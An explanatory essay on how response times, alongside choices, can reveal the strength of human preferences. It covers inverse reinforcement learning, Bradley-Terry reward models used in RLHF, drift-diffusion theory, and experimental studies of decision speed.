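# Inferring human preferences from choices and response times

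## What does it mean to infer preferences from behaviour?

Inferring someone's preferences from behaviour means working out what they want from what they do. Economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers all do this, and most of their methods start from a record of which option the person chose. That record usually doesn't include how long the person took to decide.

Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021), in *A rational model of people’s inferences about others’ preferences*, give an everyday case where the timing seems to matter. You ask a new friend whether she would rather see a film or go hiking, and she picks the film at once. You then offer a film or a museum, and she picks the film again, but only after a long pause. Her choices establish that she likes the film best and nothing about how the other two compare. Her timing suggests more. She ruled out the hike quickly and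 the museum slowly, so she probably likes museums more than hikes. (Only probably: she may have been trying to remember whether the museum opens on Mondays.)

### Reward functions and the problem of recovering them

A reward function describes numerically how good each outcome is for a person. The friend's might give the film 2, the museum 1 and the hike 0. Economists call much the same thing utility. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the classic problem as finding out whether a person prefers some events to others, "and if so, by how much". The "how much" is the difficult part, because a single choice shows which option the person prefers but very little about how strongly they prefer it.

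In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) brought this problem into machine learning and described an obstacle called degeneracy, which is that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, a reward function gives every outcome zero, so any behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb to choose among them, picking the reward function under which the observed behaviour most clearly outperforms the alternatives.

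Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), kept the ambiguity and put probabilities on it. In one of their examples an agent keeps returning to a state from which its usual action leads, by chance, to any of three places. Perhaps it values the first place, perhaps the second or the third, and the behaviour fits all of these. So they compute a probability for each candidate reward function $R$ by Bayes' rule:

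$$p(R \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto p(R) \times p(\text{behaviour} \mid R)$$

The first factor, the prior, is how plausible $R$ was before anyone observed the behaviour. The second, the likelihood, is how probable the observed behaviour would be if $R$ were the true reward. The posterior is their product, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on simulated agents, not people, in randomly generated problems, and it recovered rewards better than Ng and Russell's algorithm did.

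### The usual model of a noisy chooser

Everything now hangs on the likelihood, which needs an account of how a person gets from wanting to acting. An assumption of perfect choice would be brittle, because one slip of the finger would rule out the true reward function for good. Most of the field assumes instead that people choose better options exponentially more often. This is the Boltzmann-rational model. For a person who picks option $c$ from a set $C$,

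$$P(c \mid R) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta R(c'))}$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the person chooses. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows the person almost always takes the best option. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the formula by assuming that the person settles, on average, for an outcome within some margin of the best one. The formula is the distribution that meets this condition while assuming as little else as possible. The model has roots in the psychologist Duncan Luce's 1959 work, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) applies it to people who are still discovering what they like.

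With two options the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r = R(x_1) - R(x_2)$ for the preference strength, meaning how much more the person values the first option than the second, and let the choice $Y$ be $+1$ if the person takes the first option and $-1$ otherwise. Then

$$P(Y = +1) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta r)}$$

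With $\beta = 1$, a preference strength of 0 gives a 50% chance of choosing the first option, a strength of 1 gives 73% and a strength of 2 gives 88%. Only the product $\beta r$ appears in the formula, so choices alone cannot distinguish a person with mild tastes who chooses carefully from one with strong tastes who chooses carelessly. The formulas for reward models below leave out $\beta$, in effect setting it to 1.

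Suppose we already know that the film is worth 2 to the friend, that the hike and the museum are each independently worth 0 or 1 with equal prior probability, and that $\beta = 1$. She then picks the film with probability 0.881 over an alternative worth 0, and with probability 0.731 over an alternative worth 1. She picked the film both times, so the likelihood of her behaviour is the product of two of these probabilities, one for each choice.

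| Hike | Museum | Prior | Likelihood of both choices | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.881 × 0.881 = 0.776 | 0.299 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.881 × 0.731 = 0.644 | 0.248 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.644 | 0.248 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.731 × 0.731 = 0.534 | 0.206 |

We have learned only that each alternative is somewhat more likely to be worth 0 than we thought. We still can't tell whether she prefers the museum or the hike, because the two middle rows are still equally likely. To find out, we could offer her the museum or the hike directly, or repeat the original questions many times and see whether she picks the film 88% of the time against one alternative and 73% against the other. Either would take patience on her part, whereas we could already observe the pause when she answered the original questions.

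### Demonstrations and comparisons

Most of this literature uses two kinds of data, demonstrations and pairwise comparisons. In a demonstration the person performs the task, for instance by walking to a destination or steering a robot arm. In a pairwise comparison the person looks at two finished results and picks the better one. Jeon and colleagues treat both as choices that follow the Boltzmann formula. In a comparison the person chooses between two results, and in a demonstration they implicitly choose from all the paths they could have taken.

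Their example is a small grid with a rug in it. When a person chooses between two routes to the same goal, one across the rug and one around it, the choice shows their preference about the rug but nothing about the goal, since both routes end there. Demonstrating a route around the rug shows their preferences about both, because the alternatives include routes that never reach the goal. A demonstration therefore narrows down the reward function further, but the researcher has to guess which options the person thought they had, and a wrong guess can make the inference wrong.

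Psychologists developed a close relative of inverse reinforcement learning to explain how people understand each other. In inverse planning, one infers a goal by asking which goal would have led a planner to act as observed. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, write it as

$$P(\text{Goal} \mid \text{Actions}, \text{Environment}) \propto P(\text{Actions} \mid \text{Goal}, \text{Environment}) \times P(\text{Goal} \mid \text{Environment})$$

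which is again prior times likelihood, with Boltzmann-style noise in the actions. In their first experiment sixteen people watched a dot move through a maze with three marked goals. The animation stopped at chosen points, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. As long as the dot followed the shortest path to both goal A and goal B, they rated the two about equally. Once it had passed the obstacle and taken a step towards A, they settled on A. The model that matched these ratings best was one that also let the dot change its goal along the way. This is good evidence about how people interpret simple animations. Whether such inferences are correct about real walkers is a separate matter that the experiment did not address.

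How wrong an inferred preference can be depends on the assumed model of how the person plans. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention a smoker who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A method that treats every departure from good planning as random noise will infer that the smoker wants to smoke. In an example they constructed, an agent eats at a doughnut shop in two episodes out of three and at a vegetarian café in the third. Treating departures from good planning as noise yields a preference for doughnuts. Given the same data, a model that allows for giving in to nearby temptation assigns a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café. A mismatch between the model used for inference and the way the person really decides is called misspecification, and timing can be one of its sources.

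### How comparisons train a language model

Comparisons matter today because developers use them to train AI systems on goals that nobody can write down as a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues developed the procedure on simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). The system cuts the behaviour of the program being trained into clips one to two seconds long and selects pairs of clips on which several estimates of the reward function disagree. A contractor watches both clips and marks one as better, the two as equal, or the pair as incomparable, in which case the system discards it. The system fits a neural network's estimate of the reward so that the Bradley-Terry probabilities match the contractors' answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the program to earn more of that estimated reward. These steps run at the same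 time, so new comparisons keep correcting the estimate.

Christiano and colleagues adjusted the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random. They did this because people still make some errors when one clip is far better than the other, whereas the formula's error rate approaches zero as the difference between the clips grows.

Ouyang and colleagues carried the procedure over to a general-purpose language model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors first wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, to imitate them. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. From the rankings the team trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number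 $R(x, y)$. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x, y_w) - R(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

which is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability of the answer that the contractor gave. If the reward model puts the preferred answer 2 points ahead, the penalty is 0.13. If it rates the two equally the penalty is 0.69, and if it puts the preferred answer 2 points behind, 2.13. In the last step reinforcement learning tunes the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

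The method for learning rewards from comparisons has changed little. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls Bradley-Terry the default objective for learning rewards from pairwise preferences, and *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry reward models that guide the training of chat models in production. The sources of comparisons have changed more. *ToolRM* (2025) notes that preference pairs may come from human annotators or from synthetic generation. Synthetic pairs have no human response times.

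### Where time drops out

Christiano and colleagues store the two clips and the judgement, but not the response time. They report that contractors answered the average query in 3 to 5 seconds, but they use the figure to calculate the hours of human labour their experiments needed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent textbook, describes the typical entry in a preference dataset as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response, and warns on the same page that people make these judgements under time pressure and with possible ambiguity. If two annotators choose the same response, their entries are identical even if one saw the answer immediately and the other was close to guessing.

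Ranking makes response times harder to use. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine answers at once and split each ranking into pairwise comparisons, so a ranking of nine answers produced 36. Even if they had timed that ranking, they would have had only one response time for all 36 comparisons. Their contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Some of the disagreements must have been close calls and others real differences in taste, but we can't tell which from the labels alone.

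Methods that learn from demonstrations also leave out response times, and the $t$ in their formulas counts steps. Ramachandran and Amir take as data a list of states and the action chosen in each, so a minute's thought before the third action is not recorded. Jeon and colleagues set out to collect the many ways in which people reveal information about what they want. Their table includes language, corrections and even the state in which someone left a room, but no measure of hesitation. The closest entry is the off switch, where the moment of pressing matters because it determines how far the robot got.

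A line of algebra makes the omission exact. Let $T$ be the decision time, the part of the delay that the person spends weighing the options. Then

$$p(R \mid Y) \propto p(R)\, p(Y \mid R)$$

$$p(R \mid Y, T) \propto p(R)\, p(Y \mid R)\, p(T \mid Y, R)$$

The standard method, given by the first line, ignores decision time. This discards evidence only if, for a given choice, decision time is connected with the reward function. In that case, the conclusions are still sound as long as the model of choice is right, but they are less precise than they could be.

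To illustrate the effect of the extra factor, we can return to the friend and suppose, with invented numbers, that a quick answer is twice as likely when the alternative is worth 0 as when it is worth 1, and that a slow answer is twice as likely when the alternative is worth 1. She answered quickly on the hike and slowly on the museum, so the middle rows of the table, which were equally likely before, now give odds of four to one that she prefers the museum. This gain depends entirely on the assumed link between value and speed. Gates and colleagues take that link from the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two thresholds. The threshold it reaches determines the choice, and when it gets there determines the response time.

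### Which time?

"How long it took" can refer to several measurements. For a single choice, we can measure the response time, which runs from when the choice is presented to when the answer is recorded. It includes the decision time $T$ and non-decision time, which is spent reading, perceiving and moving. Non-decision time can be large. For example, Christiano's contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on average to respond, including watching two clips of one to two seconds each, so they may have spent much of that time just watching.

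Planning time is how long a person thinks before a move in a task with several steps. A long planning time may reflect how hard it is to work out how to reach a goal, and doesn't necessarily mean that two goals are close in value. For example, a chess player may think about a move for ten minutes without doubting that they want to win.

The speed of a movement is different again, since it concerns how a person carries out an action after choosing it. Baker and colleagues open their paper with a woman walking down a street who suddenly pauses, turns and runs the other way. Her pause may be planning time and her running is speed, and an onlooker would use both to guess whether she forgot something or has just posted a letter and is late for her next errand. The maze model can barely represent either. The penalty for a move depends on the distance covered, so a walker and a runner who cross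 the same squares produce the same data. Standing still is possible, but it carries the same penalty as a step and brings the goal no closer. If someone coded a thoughtful pause as standing still, the model could explain it only as noise.

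## Do people take longer to choose when their preference is weak?

On average, people take longer to choose when their preference is weak. Gates and colleagues list studies that found this in choices between gambles, snacks, delayed payments and ways of sharing money. Choices are slowest near indifference, where a person is equally likely to take either option.

There is very good evidence that close choices take longer on average, over many people or many repetitions. The evidence is fairly good for a stronger claim, that sorting one person's choices from fastest to slowest roughly sorts them from the strongest preference to the weakest. It is much weaker for the strongest claim, that a single response time, like the friend's pause before she turned down the museum, is evidence about a single preference.

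### Early measurements

Psychologists found this effect in perception before they looked for it in preferences. In an early experiment, D. M. Johnson showed people two lines and asked which was longer. *The Allocation of Time in Decision-Making* (Chabris, Laibson and colleagues, 2009) reports that response time fell in proportion to the logarithm of the difference in length, so doubling the difference saved about the same amount of time whether the lines were nearly equal or obviously different.

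J. F. Dashiell's 1937 study of aesthetic judgements suggested that the finding about lines also holds for tastes, at least for favourite colours, even though tastes have no right answer.

Mosteller and Nogee (1951), in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, later tried to measure how much people value money from their choices about bets. They ran the experiment in 1948–49, according to the history *Measuring the Economizing Mind*, and treated a person as indifferent between two options if the person chose each about half the time. Papers since then credit the experiment with different findings. *Revealed strength of preference* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019) lists it among the early observations that people slow down when their preference is weak. *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani) cites it for a related result, that people choose more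 consistently when one option is clearly better. The two effects usually occur together, which is useful because we can observe whether someone repeats a choice but not how strong their preference is.

### Inferring discount rates from response times

Chabris and colleagues wanted to know whether people use their thinking time sensibly. If thinking about a choice gradually improves your estimate of what each option is worth, it makes sense to keep thinking when the options seem close in value, since a little more thought might change your mind, but not when one is far ahead.

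A total of 712 people answered 27 questions of the form "Would you prefer $54 today, or $55 in 117 days?" Each person had a one-in-six chance of receiving what they had chosen on one randomly picked question, so their answers could cost them real money. The participants came from three separate studies, one on body weight, one on cognitive abilities and one run on the web. The data include the whole response time for each question.

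To say how close two options are, one needs a value for money that arrives later. Chabris and colleagues used the formula

$$V = \frac{Y}{1 + \alpha D}$$

where $Y$ is the delayed payment, $D$ the delay in days and $\alpha$ the discount rate, which is higher for more impatient people. They estimated one $\alpha$ for each study from the choices. For the web study it was 0.0050, which makes $55 in 117 days worth about $34.70 today. The $54 wins easily. Only someone with a discount rate near 0.00016 would find that question hard.

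They then converted the gap in value into a measure of difficulty that is highest when the two options are worth the same. They excluded the first two questions, when people were still getting used to the task, adjusted for people getting steadily faster with practice, and dropped the slowest 2% of responses. Difficulty explained 51%, 50% and 61% of the variance in average response time in the three studies.

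These are large effects, but they are effects on average times. Each data point is the mean time for one question over a whole study, so nearly all the variation between individual responses has cancelled out. In the body-weight study, a single response took 3.4 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8 seconds, and one person took 59 seconds. The same difficulty measure would explain far less of the variation between individual responses.

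Next they did the reverse and estimated $\alpha$ from the response times, without using the choices. Each value of $\alpha$ implies that some of the questions are hard and others easy, so they searched for the value whose pattern of hard and easy questions best matched the response times.

| Study | $\alpha$ from choices | $\alpha$ from response times |
|---|---|---|
| Body weight | 0.0094 | 0.0112 |
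| Cognition | 0.0060 | 0.0043 |
| Web | 0.0050 | 0.0051 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.97, but it rests on only three pairs of numbers, and the response times put the cognition and web studies in the wrong order. When Chabris and colleagues estimated separate discount rates for small, medium and large rewards, the correlation across the resulting nine pairs was 0.82. They wrote that the result implies choices and response times share an underlying structure, but not that anyone should estimate discount rates from response times. I think that reading is right, and it concerns groups, because the table contains no individual discount rates.

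### Estimating one person's preferences from times alone

Konovalov and Krajbich moved from groups to individuals. They give an example in which two response times from each person are enough to infer who is patient, even though we don't see what anyone chooses. Two imaginary people, Anne and Bob, choose between $25 today and $40 in two weeks, and each takes 5 seconds. They seem to be equally far from indifference, but perhaps on opposite sides of it. When the delayed payment is raised to $50, Anne takes 6 seconds and Bob takes 4. The better offer made the decision harder for Anne, so she must have been leaning towards the $25, and easier for Bob, so he must have been leaning towards waiting.

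This works perfectly only if nothing except preference strength affects response time. Since plenty of other things do, the method needs many questions per person. Konovalov and Krajbich had them from three kinds of experiment:

- In the gambling task, 39 people made 276 choices between a sure amount and a coin flip, usually one that could lose them money. They had no time limit.
- In the waiting task, 41 people made 216 choices between $25 now and up to $54 later, with 3 seconds for each.
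- In the sharing task, 30 people made 120 choices between two ways of dividing money with a stranger, with 10 seconds for each.

For each question, one can calculate which preferences would make a person indifferent between the options. Someone with a discount rate of 0.02, for example, would be indifferent between $25 today and $40 in 30 days. (The paper prints 0.0125 for this example, but its equation gives 0.02.) Konovalov and Krajbich estimated people's preferences from their choices and found that, in all three tasks, people were slowest on the questions where they were closest to indifferent according to these estimates.

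They then hid the choices and tried to recover each person's preferences from the response times. One method used the drift-diffusion model, which assumes that the drift rate, the average speed at which evidence accumulates towards one option, is proportional to the difference in value between the options. Long response times therefore suggest small differences. The simplest version assumed that everyone had the same threshold and non-decision time.

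The other method is very simple. For each question in the slowest tenth of a person's responses, it calculates the preference that would make the options tie, then averages the results. The table gives the correlation between each method's estimates and the estimates from choices.

| Preference | People | Drift-diffusion model | Slowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion (gambling) | 37 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
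| Impatience (waiting) | 39 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Dislike of getting more than the other person (sharing) | 30 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Dislike of getting less than the other person (sharing) | 29 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

The simple method did better every time. Konovalov and Krajbich point out that estimating the drift-diffusion model's several unknown parameters normally takes many trials and a record of the choices. Giving each person their own threshold and non-decision time raised three of the four correlations, to between 0.53 and 0.74, but the fourth fell to 0.09. It also produced unusable estimates for 16 of the 39 people in the waiting task, whom Konovalov and Krajbich had to exclude.

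A correlation of 0.71 means that the estimates from response times account for about half of the variation between people in the estimates from choices, and a correlation of 0.44 means they account for about a fifth. So with a hundred or more responses per person, times alone give a rough estimate of what the choices would have shown. The slowest-tenth method also makes people look more moderate than they are, because its estimate can't lie beyond the most extreme questions in the experiment.

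Response times are more useful when choices can't distinguish between people. Konovalov and Krajbich selected a few questions on which most people gave the same answer, and kept only the people who gave it. Although these people made identical choices on those questions, their median response times still correlated with the preferences estimated from the full experiment, at 0.50 for loss aversion, 0.59 for impatience, and 0.84 and 0.50 for the two preferences in the sharing task. Each correlation comes from only 19 to 26 people, so the exact sizes are unreliable, but all four are in the same direction.

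### Sorting one person's choices

Those correlations compare people with each other, so they don't show whether a person's own slow choices reflect weak preferences. Repeated choices help test this. If a slow choice reflects a weak preference, the person should be more likely to choose differently when asked the same question again.

In the gambling task, people took a median of 2.36 seconds to make choices they later reversed and 1.4 seconds to make choices they later repeated. In the waiting task, the medians were 1.36 and 1.17 seconds. The relationship held even after Konovalov and Krajbich controlled for the estimated difference in value between the options, which was supposed to explain it. They suggest that the same question may feel harder on one occasion than on another. If so, response time carries information about that occasion that an overall estimate of the person's preferences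 misses.

They also split each person's responses into a faster and a slower half and checked how many choices agreed with that person's estimated preferences.

| Task | Agreement, faster half | Agreement, slower half |
|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 89% | 80% |
| Waiting | 79% | 71% |
| Sharing, dislike of getting less | 94% | 88% |
| Sharing, dislike of getting more | 96% | 90% |

The differences are reliable but not very big. In the gambling task, 20% of slow choices went against the person's preferences, compared with 11% of fast ones. Sorting choices by speed roughly orders them by strength of preference, but a great many end up out of place.

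The slowdown also appears in research with other aims. *Item memorability has no influence on value-based decisions* tested whether people decide faster when one item is more memorable than the other. It found no sign that they do, but larger differences in value did predict faster responses.

### Do response times improve predictions of new choices?

A correlation between response times and preference strengths estimated from choices can't show that the times add information beyond the choices themselves. Testing that requires fitting a model to some of a person's choices, with and without the times, and checking which version better predicts the person's other choices.

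Clithero (2018), in *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times*, ran two experiments of this kind and compared two models. The standard model was a logistic model, which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula and used only choices. The other was a drift-diffusion model, which used both choices and response times. The drift-diffusion model predicted new choices better in both experiments, and it could also predict how long they would take. According to Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, the drift-diffusion model's predictions for Clithero's food choices missed the observed choice frequencies by 21 percentage points on average. For example, if someone picked the crisps 90% of the time, a typical prediction might have been 69%.

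*Using Process Data to Improve Choice Predictions*, a talk on consumer choice, reports a similar advantage over a standard choice model. The advantage was greater for predicting the choices of new people than for predicting further choices by people already in the data.

Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani tried a method that makes fewer assumptions, from *Time Will Tell* (2018) by Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer. It ranks lotteries much as we ranked the friend's museum and hike, by how quickly a person chooses between each one and the same reference lottery, but it also uses how often the person made each choice. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani applied it to two existing experiments, with 60 and 30 participants, in which people had faced every pair of lotteries at least a dozen times. It correctly predicted 76% and 72% of the held-out choices. The best of four standard methods, none of which used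 response times, predicted 60% and 59%.

Response times may not account for all of the impressive 13-to-16-point gain. Some choices can be predicted without them. For example, a person who usually prefers lottery A to the reference and the reference to lottery B will probably prefer A to B. The standard methods also had to assume a particular mathematical form for people's attitude to risk, and they may have predicted less accurately because that form was wrong. Clithero's comparison is similarly ambiguous because his two models differ both in the data they use and in how they represent the decision.

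The advantage also disappeared when Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani tried a harder task, predicting how often people would choose each lottery. This required an extra assumption about the noise in people's choices. In the larger experiment, the method's predictions were off by 21 percentage points, compared with 14 for the best standard model. In the smaller experiment, the errors were 26 and 19 points, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Response times can improve predictions, but a well-chosen model of choices alone can sometimes do as well or better.

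### How much does a single response time reveal?

Konovalov and Krajbich have the most direct evidence on this question. In another gambling experiment, they first asked all 61 participants whether they would accept a coin flip that would win them $12 or lose them $7.50. Someone who weighs losses 1.6 times as heavily as gains would be indifferent. Forty-four people turned it down, so they probably all weigh losses more heavily than that, but this choice doesn't show how they differ from one another.

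Among the people who refused, those who did so faster tended to be more loss-averse, as estimated from all 30 of their choices (rank correlation 0.43). If you picked two of them at random and guessed that the faster one was more loss-averse, you would be right roughly 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Among the 17 people who accepted the gamble, the more loss-averse were slower to choose, as one would expect if they were closer to indifference. If loss-averse people simply answered everything quickly, they would have been faster. But with so few people the result could easily be chance (p = 0.1), so it is only weak evidence against that explanation.

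Response times are hard to compare across people because some people are quick regardless of how strong their preference is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), a method for training reward models, therefore compares times only within groups of similar responses, such as those from one annotator. Its experiments used simulated response times, so the support for this precaution comes from earlier research on people.

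Even within one person, knowing a single response time only slightly changes how likely it is that the choice matched the person's preferences. In the gambling task, about 16% of all choices went against the person's estimated preferences, compared with 20% of choices in the slower half and 11% in the faster half.

Very slow responses are more informative than this split suggests. Konovalov and Krajbich found that short response times occur at every level of preference strength, but very long ones occur almost only when people are nearly indifferent. This is why the slowest tenth of responses worked so well. So if the friend spent her long pause comparing the museum with the film, the pause is stronger evidence that she liked them almost equally than her quick answer is that she liked the hike much less.

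## What can response times reveal that choices alone cannot?

Response times can separate how strongly a person prefers an option from how cautiously they decide, which choices alone can't do, however many we collect. The argument depends on the drift-diffusion model, which also helps explain why a very long pause is better evidence about a preference than a quick answer is.

### How the drift-diffusion model works

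The psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed the model in 1978 as a theory of how people retrieve memories, and researchers later applied it to choices between snacks, gambles and delayed payments. Suppose the friend is weighing the film against the museum. Considerations occur to her one after another, some favouring the film and some the museum. The model represents their running total, the evidence, as a number that starts at zero and changes over time:

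$$E(t) = rt + B(t)$$

Here $t$ is the time since she began weighing the options, and $r$ is her preference strength, which pushes the evidence steadily towards the option she prefers. $B(t)$ is standard Brownian noise, a random movement with mean zero and variance $t$ at time $t$. She stops as soon as the evidence reaches either $+a$, where she takes the first option ($Y = +1$), or $-a$, where she takes the second ($Y = -1$). The decision time $T$ is the time at which she stops.

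Write $\mathbb{E}[\cdot]$ for an average over many repetitions of the same choice. The model then implies

$$P(Y = +1) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-2ar)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a \tanh(ar)}{r}$$

where $\tanh$ is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. When $r = 0$, the mean decision time is $a^2$.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains how the two parameters affect choices and response times. A stronger preference makes people faster and more consistent. A higher threshold, which reflects more caution, also makes them more consistent, but slower. Consistent choices could therefore come from either strong preferences or caution, and response times distinguish the two.

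### Where the formulas come from

When the friend decides, the evidence equals $+a$ or $-a$, which we can write as $aY$. It also equals $rT + B(T)$, by the definition of $E(t)$. Averaging both expressions over many repetitions gives

$$a\,\mathbb{E}[Y] = r\,\mathbb{E}[T] + \mathbb{E}[B(T)]$$

The last term is zero, though this needs an argument. The noise has a mean of zero at any time we fix in advance, but she doesn't stop at a fixed time, and the moment she stops depends on the noise. It helps to think of $B(t)$ as a gambler's winnings from a fair game. A gambler can't make a fair game profitable by choosing when to quit, provided that the decision uses only what has already happened and the game has a finite average length. Stopping at $+a$ or $-a$ meets both conditions, so

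$$a\,\mathbb{E}[Y] = r\,\mathbb{E}[T]$$

The same reasoning gives the choice probability. The quantity $\exp(-2rE(t))$ starts at 1, and its average stays at 1 because the effects of the drift and the noise cancel out. If $p$ is the probability of choosing the first option, then at the moment of decision

$$p\,e^{-2ar} + (1-p)\,e^{2ar} = 1$$

Solving for $p$ gives the first formula above. The average choice is $\mathbb{E}[Y] = 2p - 1 = \tanh(ar)$, and dividing this by $r/a$ gives the mean decision time.

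If we discard $T$, only the formula for $p$ remains, which is the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 2a$. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) make the same observation in *Preference Learning with Response Time*. The drift-diffusion model therefore predicts the same choice frequencies as the Bradley-Terry model. It also lets us interpret $\beta$, the parameter for how reliably a person chooses, as twice that person's threshold.

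### Strong preferences look alike in choices

The table gives the model's predictions for a person with a threshold of 1. Time is measured in units over which the noise has a variance of 1.

| Preference strength $r$ | Chooses first option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

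Between strengths of 3 and 4, the choice rate rises by about a fifth of a percentage point, while the mean decision time falls by a quarter. Between 0 and 0.5, at the top of the table, the choice rate changes a lot and the mean decision time changes very little.

Suppose we count two strengths as distinguishable when the expected difference is twice its standard error. Distinguishing 3 from 4 would then take about 2,500 repetitions of each question using only choices, but about 31 using only decision times. Distinguishing 0 from 0.5 would take 34 repetitions with choices and about 850 with decision times. Response times are therefore most useful where choices are nearly unanimous. Li and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost every product it recommends. A customer may still skip some products faster than others.

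These numbers are optimistic estimates of how much response times help. We assume that decision times vary only as the model predicts, that the threshold is the same for both questions, and that we can remove the non-decision time exactly. We also ignore that anyone who hears the same question 31 times will start to answer from memory.

### Separating preference strength from caution

Suppose two people face the same pair of options. The first has a preference strength of 0.5 and a threshold of 1, while the second has a preference strength of 0.25 and a threshold of 2. Because $ar$ is 0.5 for both, both choose the first option 73% of the time. This is an identification problem, meaning that even unlimited data on their choices would not determine their preference strengths.

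Their mean decision times are 0.92 and 3.70. Rearranging the equation from the gambling argument gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[T]} = \frac{r}{a}$$

Choices reveal $ar$, and the average choice divided by the average time reveals $r/a$. Multiplying the two gives $r^2$, and dividing the first by the second gives $a^2$.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| $ar$, from choices | 0.5 | 0.5 |
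| Mean choice | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Mean decision time | 0.92 | 3.70 |
| $r/a$, from choices and times | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Preference strength $r$ | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Threshold $a$ | 1 | 2 |

Time alone is not a reliable measure of preference strength. A third person with a preference strength of 0.5 and a threshold of 2 would take 3.05 units of time on average, over three times as long as the first person, whose preference is equally strong. We can tell that the extra time comes from caution because the third person is also more consistent, choosing the first option 88% of the time.

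The separation works only once we have set the scale of the noise. Suppose the evidence is $rt + sB(t)$, where $s$ is the size of the noise. If we double $r$, $a$ and $s$ together, the evidence and the thresholds both double, so the person makes the same choices at the same times. We could not detect the change from any data on choices and times. Preference strength in this model is therefore always relative to the noise, and setting $s = 1$ is a convention.

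The convention is harmless for one person answering many questions, as long as their thinking is about equally noisy throughout. Comparing people is harder. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses drift rates to average preferences over a population, treating a drift rate twice as large as a preference twice as intense. This requires everyone to have the same noise scale, and response times alone aren't enough to check this. If one person's thinking is noisier than another's, the same preference will appear weaker in that person.

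Non-decision time causes a more practical problem. Suppose the people with strengths of 3 and 4 and thresholds of 1 each need 0.3 units to read the question and press a key. If we mistakenly use the whole response time, their ratios are 1.58 and 1.82. The order is right, but the gap has shrunk by three quarters. Li and colleagues assume that non-decision time is constant and known for each person. However, a long answer takes longer to read regardless of what the reader thinks of it. Sawarni and colleagues point out that while researchers often treat non-decision time as constant for images, it may depend on the text in language tasks.

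The fastest responses are informative, as are average times. Over a very short time, drift contributes almost nothing, so the evidence must reach a threshold almost entirely through noise, and how rarely this happens depends mainly on how far away the threshold is. Echenique and colleagues use this to estimate a threshold that many people share, even if their preferences differ and each of them makes only one choice. Their first estimate converged slowly in numerical experiments, so they added a correction. The method relies most on the fastest responses, where an error about non-decision time matters most.

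### What one decision time adds

So far we have used averages over repeated choices, but the friend answered each question only once. For a single choice $y$ made at time $t$, the model gives the joint probability density

$$p(y, t \mid r, a) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, f_0(t)\, \exp\!\left(ary - \frac{r^2 t}{2}\right)$$

where $f_0(t)$ is the density of decision times for a person with the same threshold who is exactly indifferent. It doesn't depend on $r$, so everything the observation shows about preference strength is in the exponential.

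The exponential splits into one factor that depends on the choice and another that depends on the time, so choice and time are statistically independent for a given preference strength and threshold. The friend takes as long on average to pick against her preference as to pick in line with it. Her choice is evidence about which option she prefers, and her response time is evidence about how strongly she prefers it.

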